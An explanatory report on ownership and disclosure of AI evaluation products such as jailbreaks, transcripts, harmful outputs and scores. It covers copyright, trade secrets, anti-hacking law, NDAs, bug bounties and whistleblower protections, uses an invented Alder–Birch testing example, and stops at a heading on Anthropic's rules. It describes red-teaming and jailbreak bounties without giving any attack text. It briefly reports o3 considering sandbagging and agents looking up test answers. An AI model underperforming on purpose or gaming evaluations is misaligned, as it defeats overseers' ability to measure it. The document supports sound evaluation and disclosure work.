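# Who Owns, and Who May Disclose, the Jailbreaks and Test Transcripts That AI Evaluators Produce

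## What do evaluators produce when they test a model?

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities, and so do people outside those companies. They want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether the developer's protections against such help work. An *evaluator* is a person or organization outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's evidence about it. Evaluators' work produces successful attacks, long records of what the model did, dangerous answers, scores and reports. People disagree about who should control this material because some of it could help a criminal, some of it is the only evidence with which an outsider could check the developer's safety claims, and quite often the same file is both.

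### Safeguards, jailbreaks, elicitation and transcripts

A *safeguard* is any measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and they add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A jailbreak may work for only one kind of request, while a *universal jailbreak* works across a wide range of harmful requests. The *working attack* is the complete prompt or procedure, in a form that someone else could reuse. People can know that a jailbreak exists, and even what it unlocked, without having the working attack.

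The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested by December 2025, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. These jailbreaks are getting harder to find in some cases. Of two models released six months apart, the later one took an expert about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak for biological misuse. But progress is uneven. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

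*Elicitation* is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools, extra training or the removal of safeguards. Its purpose is to measure capability, whereas a jailbreak shows that the model's protections failed. The two overlap because a model that refuses every question about viruses reveals little about what it knows. Evaluators therefore jailbreak it, or ask the developer for a "helpful-only" version that answers any request. Testing without safeguards also simulates an attacker who has already got past them, as *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, points out (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025).

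Effort of this kind changes results a lot. In late 2024, the best scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and breaks up its tasks) raised average success on a software engineering test by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal scaffold, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A low score can therefore mean that the model is weak or that the testers put in too little effort.

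The *transcript* is the full record of a test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide it into three parts:

- The inputs are everything the model receives before it acts: the task, the standing instructions and the tools.
- The execution is the loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result or the error message and goes on, sometimes for thousands of steps.
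- The outputs are the final answer and its grading, including the grader's rubric and decision.

Where available, the transcript also holds the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, which developers often keep hidden.

Test transcripts are long and numerous. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes thousands of transcripts from automated safety tests, many with the equivalent of dozens of pages of text, and a single study that covered 6,390 of them. Evaluators increasingly search transcripts with AI tools. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses such tools to catch models cheating on its tests, as described in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. The volume of text also makes disclosure harder, because someone has to find every dangerous passage before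 a transcript can be made public.

### What each product would give a reader

The **working attack** lets its reader repeat the jailbreak. The developer wants it to fix the hole, and other developers want it in case their own models have the same one. People who want a live product to help them with a weapon also want it. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorted the products of biology testing into three levels of secrecy. It put specific vulnerabilities in the most private level, for the developer, the evaluator and others who need them for a decision, such as national security agencies. Wider sharing could follow a fix or a preset period, such as 12 months. That makes sense if an attack becomes less dangerous with time, which depends on the fix working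 and on no other model having the same weakness.

The **elicitation set-up** is the prompts, tools, scaffold and any extra training data used in a test. Other evaluators could use it to reproduce a result, and sceptics could use it to judge whether the test was serious. A malicious user could use it to get more out of a model, including models that anyone can download, which their developers cannot recall and fix. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many experts favoured publishing the set-up but there was no consensus, so it went into the middle tier, for trusted networks only. A public report might still give the hours spent or the general principles. McCaslin and colleagues go further and ask for a detailed public account of the methods, with the sensitive parts going to an independent third party who attests to them.

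The **raw transcript** can contain all of the other items except the written conclusion, and it is the best item for checking a claim. Kirgis and colleagues collect cases in which the transcript contradicted or complicated the score. Some agents had looked up the answers online. In its chain of thought, OpenAI's o3 model considered underperforming on a test but then answered honestly, so its result was the same as if it had never considered it. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls performing below one's capabilities on evaluations "sandbagging".) From the transcripts of an airline customer-service test, Kirgis and colleagues concluded that faulty and ambiguous tasks had lowered one measure of performance by nearly 50%.

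Researchers and regulators would want transcripts for this reason. Rival developers might want them for a worse reason, since transcripts can expose a company's private instructions and its model's reasoning. Disclosure also carries a safety risk. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that detailed transcripts might reveal information about specific pathogens, scaffolding methods or weak points in safeguards. They place transcripts of a developer's own attack testing at the most permissive of three levels of disclosure to evaluators.

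That record includes the **harmful output**, the dangerous answer itself. Its danger does not depend on the model, because leaked instructions remain useful even after the developer blocks the jailbreak. But specialists have to read the answer to judge how serious the jailbreak was. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, because compliance alone does not show whether the answer is accurate or whether a novice could follow it. *Redaction*, the removal of specific passages before publication, helps. A sample by McCaslin and colleagues leaves out the names of the pathogen and genes, along with the laboratory steps, but still shows how hard the question was.

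A **score** might be a percentage of correct answers or the number of hours a jailbreak took. Customers, journalists and officials want scores because they are short and look comparable. Scores carry little risk, though one can point attackers towards a badly protected model. More often, the harm is that a score gives a false impression. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that led testers to underestimate Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

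The last thing evaluators produce is the **written conclusion**, for example that a model's safeguards would stop a novice. Governments and customers act on it. Publishing it seldom helps an attacker, unless it confirms a specific new threat, and the usual harm is to the developer's reputation. The same isn't necessarily true of the supporting detail. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want more transparency behind a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, while researchers who find that a model has one may choose to keep most details private. Both positions are sensible, but together they would leave the public with more detail about the reassuring tests than about the alarming ones.

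The material evaluators produce generally becomes less dangerous as it moves from the attack to the conclusion, but it also becomes harder to check. Readers therefore have to take the items that are easiest to publish on trust.

### Four kinds of finder

**Bounty participants** take part in a *bug bounty*, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws under set terms. OpenAI and Anthropic both run one for jailbreaks that unlock weapons-related help. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a *non-disclosure agreement* (NDA), a contract that forbids a party to reveal specified information.

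**Researchers who report unasked** have no such agreement. They find a jailbreak on their own and then look for someone to tell. Probing for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and a *safe harbor*, which is a promise or law that shields good-faith researchers from legal action or account bans, may not clearly apply to jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI, with partly redacted evidence of guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. One bad experience is weak evidence about a whole industry, but *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by specialists in software security, machine learning and law, similarly argues that the norms for reporting flaws in AI lag far behind those for software.

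**Evaluators under contract** get access that the other two do not. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards and, for several organisations, direct access to the chain of thought. These evaluators also sign NDAs. They often have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, whereas the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. An *embedded evaluator* has even more access, because its staff work inside the developer and can use internal systems.

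**Government institutes**, such as the UK AI Security Institute, test models on behalf of a state. The UK institute had evaluated more than 30 models by the end of 2025, and until then it had shared its results mainly within government and with the companies. The institute says its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. When it published, it gave aggregated results, did not aim to compare named models or developers, and withheld the details of high-risk tasks.

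### Owning, holding and revealing

Arguments about this material often confuse who *owns* it, who *holds* a copy and who *may reveal* it, which can be three different parties. The owner has legal rights in the text, code or secret and can license it or stop others from using it. A holder has a copy on a server or laptop or, if it is a short prompt, may simply remember it. Whether someone may reveal it depends on contracts, laws and promises.

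The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published separate the right to use work product from the right to publish it. An evaluator either keeps the right to use its work product for research or receives that right back under licence. But the work product counts as OpenAI's confidential information, and the evaluator needs written approval to publish it.

Anyone who attacks a model through the developer's service sends the attack to the developer's computers, so the developer may hold a copy before the finder reports anything. It probably won't know which of its many conversations matters. OpenAI, however, offers some evaluators "zero-data retention", under which it does not store their exchanges, and a tester who downloads an open model can run it privately. Several developers also share many details of their evaluations with national institutes, according to *What do model reports say about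 their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

Evaluators may be allowed to disclose a finding only after a certain date. An *embargo* is a fixed period during which a finding stays private, whereas an NDA may have no end date. In *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, the finder tells the affected maker first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. A *clearinghouse* is an independent body that receives reports, passes them to all affected parties and coordinates publication.

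### An invented example: one week of biology testing

In this hypothetical example, a developer called Alder is about to release a model. It hires Birch, a four-person firm, to test the model's biology safeguards for a week, and Birch signs an NDA. Alder supplies two versions of the model, one with every safeguard switched on and one that refuses nothing.

On Monday and Tuesday, Birch builds its elicitation set-up on the unprotected version. On Wednesday, it runs 200 questions several times each, which produces 1,400 transcripts and a score. On Thursday, a tester finds a universal jailbreak in the protected version. On Friday, two outside biologists read twelve of the resulting answers on Birch's screens and judge two of the answers seriously dangerous. Birch then writes its report.

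| Item | Who ends up with a copy | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Working attack | Birch's tester; Alder's safeguards team; Alder's server logs | One sentence: testers found a universal jailbreak and Alder fixed it |
| Elicitation set-up | Birch, which plans to reuse it; Alder has a description only | Hours spent and a general list of methods |
| Raw transcripts | Birch, for 90 days; Alder's server logs | Nothing |
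| Harmful outputs | Birch and Alder, inside the transcripts; the two biologists remember the gist | One example with the dangerous details blacked out |
| Score | Birch, Alder, a government institute | The number |
| Written conclusion | Birch, Alder and the institute, in full | A paragraph in Alder's own report on the model |

If the contract gives Alder ownership of everything Birch wrote that week, Alder owns a working attack that a Birch employee invented and still remembers. A month later, Birch tests a model from Alder's rival, Cedar, and the tester suspects that the same attack would work on it. Trying the attack might use Alder's confidential information, but skipping it might leave Cedar's users exposed. Cedar can't ask about the attack because it doesn't know it exists. The institute has the full conclusion and signed nothing with Birch, but it has no transcripts. The biologists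 know how bad the two answers were but have no copy to show anyone.

Birch deletes its transcripts after 90 days, as the contract requires. A university biologist then reads Alder's paragraph and doubts that the safeguards would stop a novice. Birch remembers its reasoning but can no longer consult the transcripts. Alder's server logs are now the only complete copy, and the contract doesn't require Alder to check them.

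## What does the law say about owning this material and revealing it without permission?

In the Birch example, a tester wrote the prompt, the model generated the answer, and Alder's servers recorded both. Under US law, quite possibly nobody holds a copyright in either one, but the tester can still get into serious trouble for revealing them.

### Copyright in prompts and answers

US copyright protects original human expression once it has been written down or recorded. It doesn't protect ideas or methods, and a jailbreak is mostly method. In *Copyrightability of AI Prompts*, Behr, Nimonaj and colleagues (2025) report a general understanding in the US that prompts can't be copyrighted because they are functional and usually short. They suggest that a prompt as original as a haiku might qualify, whatever its author used it for, but they call this argument a stretch and know of no court that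 has tested it.

Some jailbreaks are long and inventive enough for their authors to argue that copyright protects them, but winning would only let them stop people from copying the wording. Anyone could still rewrite the same attack in other words. Before suing over an American work, the author must also register it and deposit a copy with the Copyright Office, where the public can normally inspect it, so a lawsuit could expose a working attack.

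The European Union uses a different test, under which a work must be the "author's own intellectual creation". The author must have made free and creative choices, and technical necessity must not have dictated the result. A prompt tuned purely to get past a classifier seems to have a weak claim to protection under that test too.

The law is clearer on the model's answers. The U.S. Copyright Office's position, summarised in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (29 January 2025), is that copyright covers AI output only where a human determined enough of its expressive elements, and that merely supplying prompts isn't enough. The underlying report limits this to "current generally available technology" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025), so the Office could change its position if prompts came to give users finer control. The Supreme Court has since declined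 to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which leaves in place the rule that an AI system can't be an author. *Allen v. Perlmutter*, which may show how far prompting can make a person the author, was still pending in Colorado on 28 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

Different parts of a single transcript can have different owners, and large parts can have none. The evaluator probably has copyright in a long task description or a grading rubric, because a person wrote it. The model's answers and its chain of thought probably belong to nobody. If the model fetched a web page during the test, the page's author keeps whatever rights they had.

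### What the developers' terms transfer

Developers address ownership in their terms. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since 1 January, users keep their rights in their input and own the output. OpenAI transfers to them its rights in the output, "if any". OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* have the same clause for the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, as did a 2025 version of its agreement for business customers.

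Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms also transfer its rights in outputs to the user, but only if the user complies with the terms. A jailbreak usually breaches them, so under a literal reading, a researcher who jailbreaks Claude might never receive Anthropic's rights in the dangerous answer. Google promises in its terms of 22 May 2024 not to claim ownership of original content that its services generate.

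A contract can't create a copyright that the law doesn't grant, so a clause saying "you own the output" mostly means that the developer won't claim it. Owning the text also doesn't stop the developer from using it. Under its terms, OpenAI may use what people type and receive to improve its services, enforce its policies and keep the services safe, and it may use any feedback without paying for it. A researcher who types a jailbreak into ChatGPT has therefore given OpenAI permission to study the attack and fix the vulnerability.

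Evaluators under contract often agree to a work-product clause, which decides who owns what they make during the job. Without one, US law would favour the evaluator. An employer owns the copyright in what its employees write at work, so any copyright in Birch's attack would belong to Birch, and Alder wouldn't acquire it just by paying for the work. Alder would need a signed transfer or, for a few kinds of commissioned work, a signed agreement to treat it as made for hire. A work-product clause in a signed contract meets that need. It can also cover things outside copyright, such as methods and raw data, because Birch can promise not to use or reveal them.

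### Whose secret is a jailbreak?

Trade-secret law seems to fit better because it can protect a method. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 11 May 2016, a trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that has value because other people don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. Misappropriation requires "improper means", such as theft, misrepresentation or the breach of a duty of secrecy. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which member states had to apply by June 2018, likewise lets people study and test a product on public sale unless they have a valid legal duty not to.

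A jailbreak can expose a developer's secret instructions or safeguard designs, and the working attack may itself be a secret. Alder would struggle to claim the attack as its own secret before Birch reported it, because Alder didn't know it existed. Birch has the better claim. It can keep the attack private, reuse it in other tests and charge for its skill. But if a university student finds the same attack independently, Birch can't stop the student from using it, and once anyone publishes it, neither company has a secret left to protect.

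The law is less clear on the developer's hidden material, and the best-known lawsuit on the subject ended without settling the question. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI assistant for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in Massachusetts in February 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), OpenEvidence accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to get into the assistant and then prompting it to reveal its system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its model. Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing, then bought Pathway. OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit in October 2025 but planned to press the same allegations against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025).

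In the Doximity case, the defendants argued that the instructions weren't secret because anyone could have obtained them by asking the assistant. OpenEvidence did not contest this. It filed a new complaint without the trade-secret and copyright claims, as Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* recounts, and its breach-of-contract claims survived another motion to dismiss. A third suit, against Veracity Health, was headed for settlement at the end of October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). OpenEvidence and Doximity had also settled by 20 October 2026, according to Hughes's *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (2026).

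So no judge in these cases decided whether prompting a model for its secrets counts as improper means. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* suggests that a court might treat such prompts as the breach of an existing duty, which is improper, or as something like reverse engineering, which isn't.

A researcher who logs in under their own name is in a stronger position than a rival who uses someone else's credentials, since using false credentials is a form of misrepresentation. The researcher's position is weaker where the developer's terms forbid reverse engineering, as they usually do. But in *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal court in California held that breaking such a term did not by itself make reverse engineering improper under that state's trade-secret law. A developer objecting to the breach would then be making a contract argument, as OpenEvidence ended up doing.

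### Does contract settle the matter?

Steptoe concludes that AI developers should have strong terms of use. Between an evaluator and a developer, ownership mostly matters little because contract decides who may do what. A user can own an answer and still lose their account for the way they obtained it. OpenAI's outside evaluators can use their work product for research but need permission to publish it.

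A contract claim doesn't reach outsiders who get hold of the material. Suppose Birch's tester leaks the transcripts to a journalist who has never dealt with Alder. Alder can't sue the journalist for breach of contract, but it might have a trade-secret claim if the journalist knew, or should have known, that the tester was breaching a duty of secrecy. The journalist would invoke the First Amendment in defense. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected people who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call on a matter of public concern and had taken no part in recording it. That precedent would help the journalist defend publishing a transcript that showed Alder had misled the public, but it would probably help much less with a complete set of weapons instructions.

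Contract also can't override a statute, which matters when the person receiving the material is a government official.

### The researcher who signed nothing

Researchers who have never signed an NDA still accept the developer's terms when they open an account, and most jailbreak research breaks those terms. OpenAI forbids users to bypass its safety mitigations or to extract output automatically, the usual way for a tester to collect a few thousand answers. Google's 2024 terms ban jailbreaking and adversarial prompting outside its own safety and bug-testing programmes. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 bans jailbreaks aimed at harmful output unless Anthropic has authorised them.

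In each case the testing itself is the breach, even if the researcher never tells anyone. OpenAI's consumer terms impose no general duty to keep findings confidential, but they require users to follow a separate policy on sharing and publication. By contrast, a researcher who signed an NDA has permission to run the test but must keep quiet about it.

The most likely penalty is losing the account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites researchers whose accounts companies suspended without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A ban can also end other projects that depend on the same model. OpenAI now lets suspended users appeal through its support team. Its European terms also require it to decide "reasonably and objectively", and say it will usually make reasonable efforts to warn users before closing an account so that they can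 export their data. The US terms contain no such promise for people who break the rules, so a researcher there who keeps transcripts only in a ChatGPT account could lose them along with the account.

It is unclear how much research this prevents. Longpre and colleagues describe people who test milder attacks, or share findings only with close contacts, because they don't know how a company will react. These observations come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so they are good evidence that the fear exists among people who do this work, but not of how common it is.

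The developer could sue for breach of contract, but this is less attractive because it would have to show that the breach cost it money. The dispute might also stay out of public view, because under the US terms, individuals and OpenAI must take most disputes to private arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account. Either side can still ask a court for an order to stop unauthorised use or abuse of the service. European users can go to their local courts.

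Anti-hacking law is more frightening because it carries criminal penalties. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding the authorization one has, and companies can also sue under it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (June 2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds their authorization by entering a part of the computer that is off limits to them, not by misusing a part they are allowed to enter. The Court left open whether a written policy alone can put something off limits.

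On that reading, an ordinary jailbreaker has a good defence, because they have permission to send text to the model and only send text and receive replies. Courts don't have to accept this defence, though, and one recent ruling gives reason for caution. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose AI agent could shop in a customer's logged-in Amazon account without identifying itself as an AI. Amazon's terms required that identification. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered a preliminary injunction and found that Amazon would likely win under the federal act, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). The case concerned access to customers' accounts, which is quite different from persuading a chatbot to answer a question, but the judge found likely hacking in a dispute where Amazon relied on its terms of service.

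The risk is much higher after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court for the western states held that a company acted without authorization when it kept using Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. A banned researcher who opens a second account to finish a project could turn a contract dispute into a hacking claim.

Since 19 May 2022, the US Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy helps, but it doesn't bind private companies or state prosecutors, and it defines research in terms of security flaws. Longpre and colleagues had to widen that definition themselves to include a model's unwanted answers.

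### Section 1201 and the refused exemption

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, passed in 1998, prohibits people from getting around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also prohibits supplying tools made for that purpose. Whether this covers a jailbreak depends on what copyrighted work, if any, the safeguard protects. If the model's answer has no copyright, getting past a refusal to obtain it may fall outside the section. The developer would have a stronger case if the jailbreak exposed hidden instructions or source code. OpenEvidence made a claim of this kind before it dropped its copyright claims, so that case produced no ruling on this issue either.

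Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from section 1201, on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office. Security researchers already had an exemption, and in the 2024 round campaigners asked for one covering research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Librarian refused it in the rule that took effect on 28 October 2024. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' main problems, such as suspended accounts, came from developers' control over their own services, and an exemption wouldn't have fixed them.

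That reasoning is fair but incomplete. An exemption would not have restored anyone's account. However, the refusal did not establish that jailbreaking is lawful, so researchers did not get the assurance they had asked for. The next round of exemptions is due in October 2027. Even a favourable decision then would cover only bypassing the measure. The Librarian has no power to exempt the supply of tools, and a developer might argue that publishing a working attack counts as supplying one.

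### The researcher who signed an NDA

Evaluators under an NDA face little legal risk for hacking as long as they stay within the agreed test, because the developer has given them permission. Their legal risk comes mainly from what they disclose afterwards.

Revealing a confidential finding is a breach of contract. The developer can seek damages or a court order to stop further disclosure. It can also end the evaluator's access, which for a small firm might mean losing most of its business. If the material includes the developer's trade secrets, the disclosure can also be misappropriation, because the evaluator has breached a duty of secrecy. US courts can double the damages if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious.

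The NDA can cover the evaluator's own findings, so it makes little difference who wrote the prompt. Some bounty programmes put similar conditions on people who report jailbreaks. If the NDA has no end date, the evaluator may still have to keep quiet about an attack that stopped working years ago, at least until the information becomes public in some other way.

### Safe harbors: the 2024 proposal and what followed

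In March 2024, Longpre and his 22 co-authors asked AI companies for two promises. Under a *legal* safe harbor, a company would not sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. Under a *technical* safe harbor, it would not suspend those researchers' accounts for the testing. The second promise is included because protection from lawsuits does little for researchers who have lost access to their accounts.

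A good-faith researcher and a criminal look the same in a server log. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies could either let trusted universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers in advance, or properly review suspensions when researchers complain. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, several of them add that nobody would get blanket immunity, because researchers would have to justify their conduct afterwards. This answers the worry about criminals fairly well, but researchers would find out whether they were protected only after taking the risk.

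At that time the existing promises mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as breaking into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI was an exception, because after seeing a draft of the proposal it extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the proposal describes the scope as somewhat ambiguous. But OpenAI had earlier described the *New York Times*'s probing of its model as hacking when it asked a court to dismiss the newspaper's copyright lawsuit.

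Adoption since then has been patchy. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other companies, published a safe harbor for good-faith AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to treat such research as authorised, take no legal action over it and waive any conflicting terms of service. The promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so a business that builds its product on another developer's model can't waive that developer's rules. Anthropic and Google allow jailbreak research that they have authorised, but this doesn't protect researchers without authorisation, who were the main concern of the 2024 proposal.

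Governments have acted mainly on ordinary cybersecurity. Portugal changed its cybercrime law in December 2025 to exempt good-faith researchers who look for vulnerabilities and report them promptly. A jailbreak that produces advice on a pathogen may not be a vulnerability in that sense. The EU's code of practice contains the closest official counterpart to what Longpre and colleagues wanted, though with conditions.

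### What an NDA cannot silence in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, bars companies that train the largest models from using contracts or policies to stop covered employees from reporting certain dangers, and from retaliating against those who do. An employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to deal with the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. The first ground is unusually helpful because the employee needn't show that anybody broke the law.

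But a "covered employee" is an employee whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so outside evaluators don't qualify. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

SB 53 requires larger developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risk, but it also lets them redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify any redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

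Federal trade-secret law is more useful to an outsider. Since 11 May 2016 it has given immunity to any individual, employee or not, who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity applies to claims under federal and state trade-secret law. The statute doesn't mention breach of contract, so an evaluator who hands transcripts to an official might still have to persuade a judge that enforcing the NDA would be against public policy. The immunity also doesn't protect someone who tells the press or obtains the material unlawfully.

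A narrower rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, in force since August 2011, directly limits confidentiality agreements. Nobody may use one to impede an individual from contacting the Commission's staff about a possible securities violation. The rule could matter if a developer told investors that its safeguards had passed a test they had failed.

### European rules on evaluators and confidentiality

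The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects a much wider group of people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work, including the self-employed and contractors' staff. Member states had to apply it by 17 December 2021, and it has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. A person who has reasonable grounds to believe that a disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach isn't liable for breaking an NDA, and they can't sign this protection away. They can normally go public only if the authorities have failed to act, usually within three months, or if the public is in imminent danger. The Trade Secrets Directive adds a defence for anyone who reveals wrongdoing to protect the general public interest.

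Authorities can also obtain evaluation results without a whistleblower. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, in force since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models must document their tests and results and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, as Steptoe notes. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and its enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. This doesn't make the information public, because Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. An evaluator appointed by the Commission is therefore bound by a statutory duty of confidentiality instead of the developer's NDA. That duty has an exception for disclosures that the Trade Secrets Directive permits.

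The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Charnock and colleagues point out that it calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means in practice. They list NDAs among the legal safeguards that could make deeper access safe.

The code is more exact about publication. Developers that sign it agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models after release. They also agree not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against those evaluators for testing the models or publishing what they find. The evaluators must avoid disrupting the service, misusing personal data, endangering the public or threatening anyone with their findings. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication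 by at most 30 business days, except in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons would be an obvious candidate for a longer delay, so the deadline is least firm for the most disputed findings.

The table applies these rules to Birch's tester, who worked for an outside firm before Alder released its model. The European rows cover the case where Birch and Alder operate in the EU and Alder has signed the code.

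| Rule | Who can rely on it | Could Birch's tester? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only the developer's own employees, in certain safety roles | No |
| US trade-secret immunity | Any individual reporting a suspected violation to an official or lawyer | Yes, but only against trade-secret claims |
| US securities rule | Any individual contacting the Commission | Yes, about securities violations |
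| EU Whistleblower Directive | People who learned of a breach through work | Yes, if the report concerns a breach of EU law |
| EU Trade Secrets Directive | Anyone revealing wrongdoing in the public interest | Yes, against trade-secret claims |
| EU code of practice | Evaluators whom a signatory gives access after release | No, because Birch tested before release |

Nearly every "yes" depends on somebody having broken the law, and a weak safeguard usually isn't illegal. California's SB 53 offers one promising route. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except those made reasonably and in good faith. If Alder announced that its safeguards would stop a novice, and Birch's transcripts showed that Alder knew otherwise, the tester could report a suspected violation to the attorney general and claim the federal trade-secret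 immunity. If Alder said nothing false and the tester just thinks the safeguards are too weak, none of the American rules in the table would help, and the tester would need Alder's permission to say so publicly.

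## What may people say after reporting a jailbreak to a developer?

A contract bound Birch's tester from the first day, but someone who finds a jailbreak alone has usually signed nothing. What they may say afterwards therefore depends mostly on where they report it. In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun paying for universal jailbreaks that get a model to help with biological weapons, and they impose their strictest secrecy rules on those reports.

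### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI opened its first biology bounty on 17 July 2025, for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks by itself. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten of OpenAI's questions about biological and chemical dangers, starting from an empty conversation. The first team to do so with several prompts would receive $10,000, and OpenAI could pay smaller sums for partial successes. Applicants sent their name, affiliation, track record and a 150-word plan. OpenAI also invited people from a list of vetted testers.

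The published terms have one line on disclosure, which puts all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under the NDA. Completions are the model's answers. Communications presumably include OpenAI's verdict on a submission, so participants couldn't publicly dispute a rejection. On a literal reading, they can't even say that a jailbreak exists.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept nearly the same terms that August, but the prompt now also had to avoid triggering moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened on 23 April, had five questions instead of ten and no prize for using several prompts. The wording of the secrecy clause did not change.

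On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned this round into a continuing private programme and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Participants still sign an NDA, but the new announcement omits the earlier line about what the NDA covers. OpenAI may have narrowed the clause, but there is no sign that it did. Barton-Cooper and Gleave still quoted the old wording as OpenAI's position in August. Both read the secrecy as indefinite, and OpenAI's announcements give no end date. OpenAI also said it would tell its researchers about later changes in scope, so outsiders may not know which models the bounty covers at a given time.

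People whom OpenAI doesn't accept have few alternatives. OpenAI (2026) launched a public safety bounty in March 2026 for problems such as hijacked AI agents, leaked company information and ways around account bans, but it excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to harming users and have a discrete fix. A finder could try to submit a weapons jailbreak under that exception, but OpenAI would have to overlook its explicit exclusion of jailbreaks to accept it.

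### Anthropic's different rules for weapons and hacking

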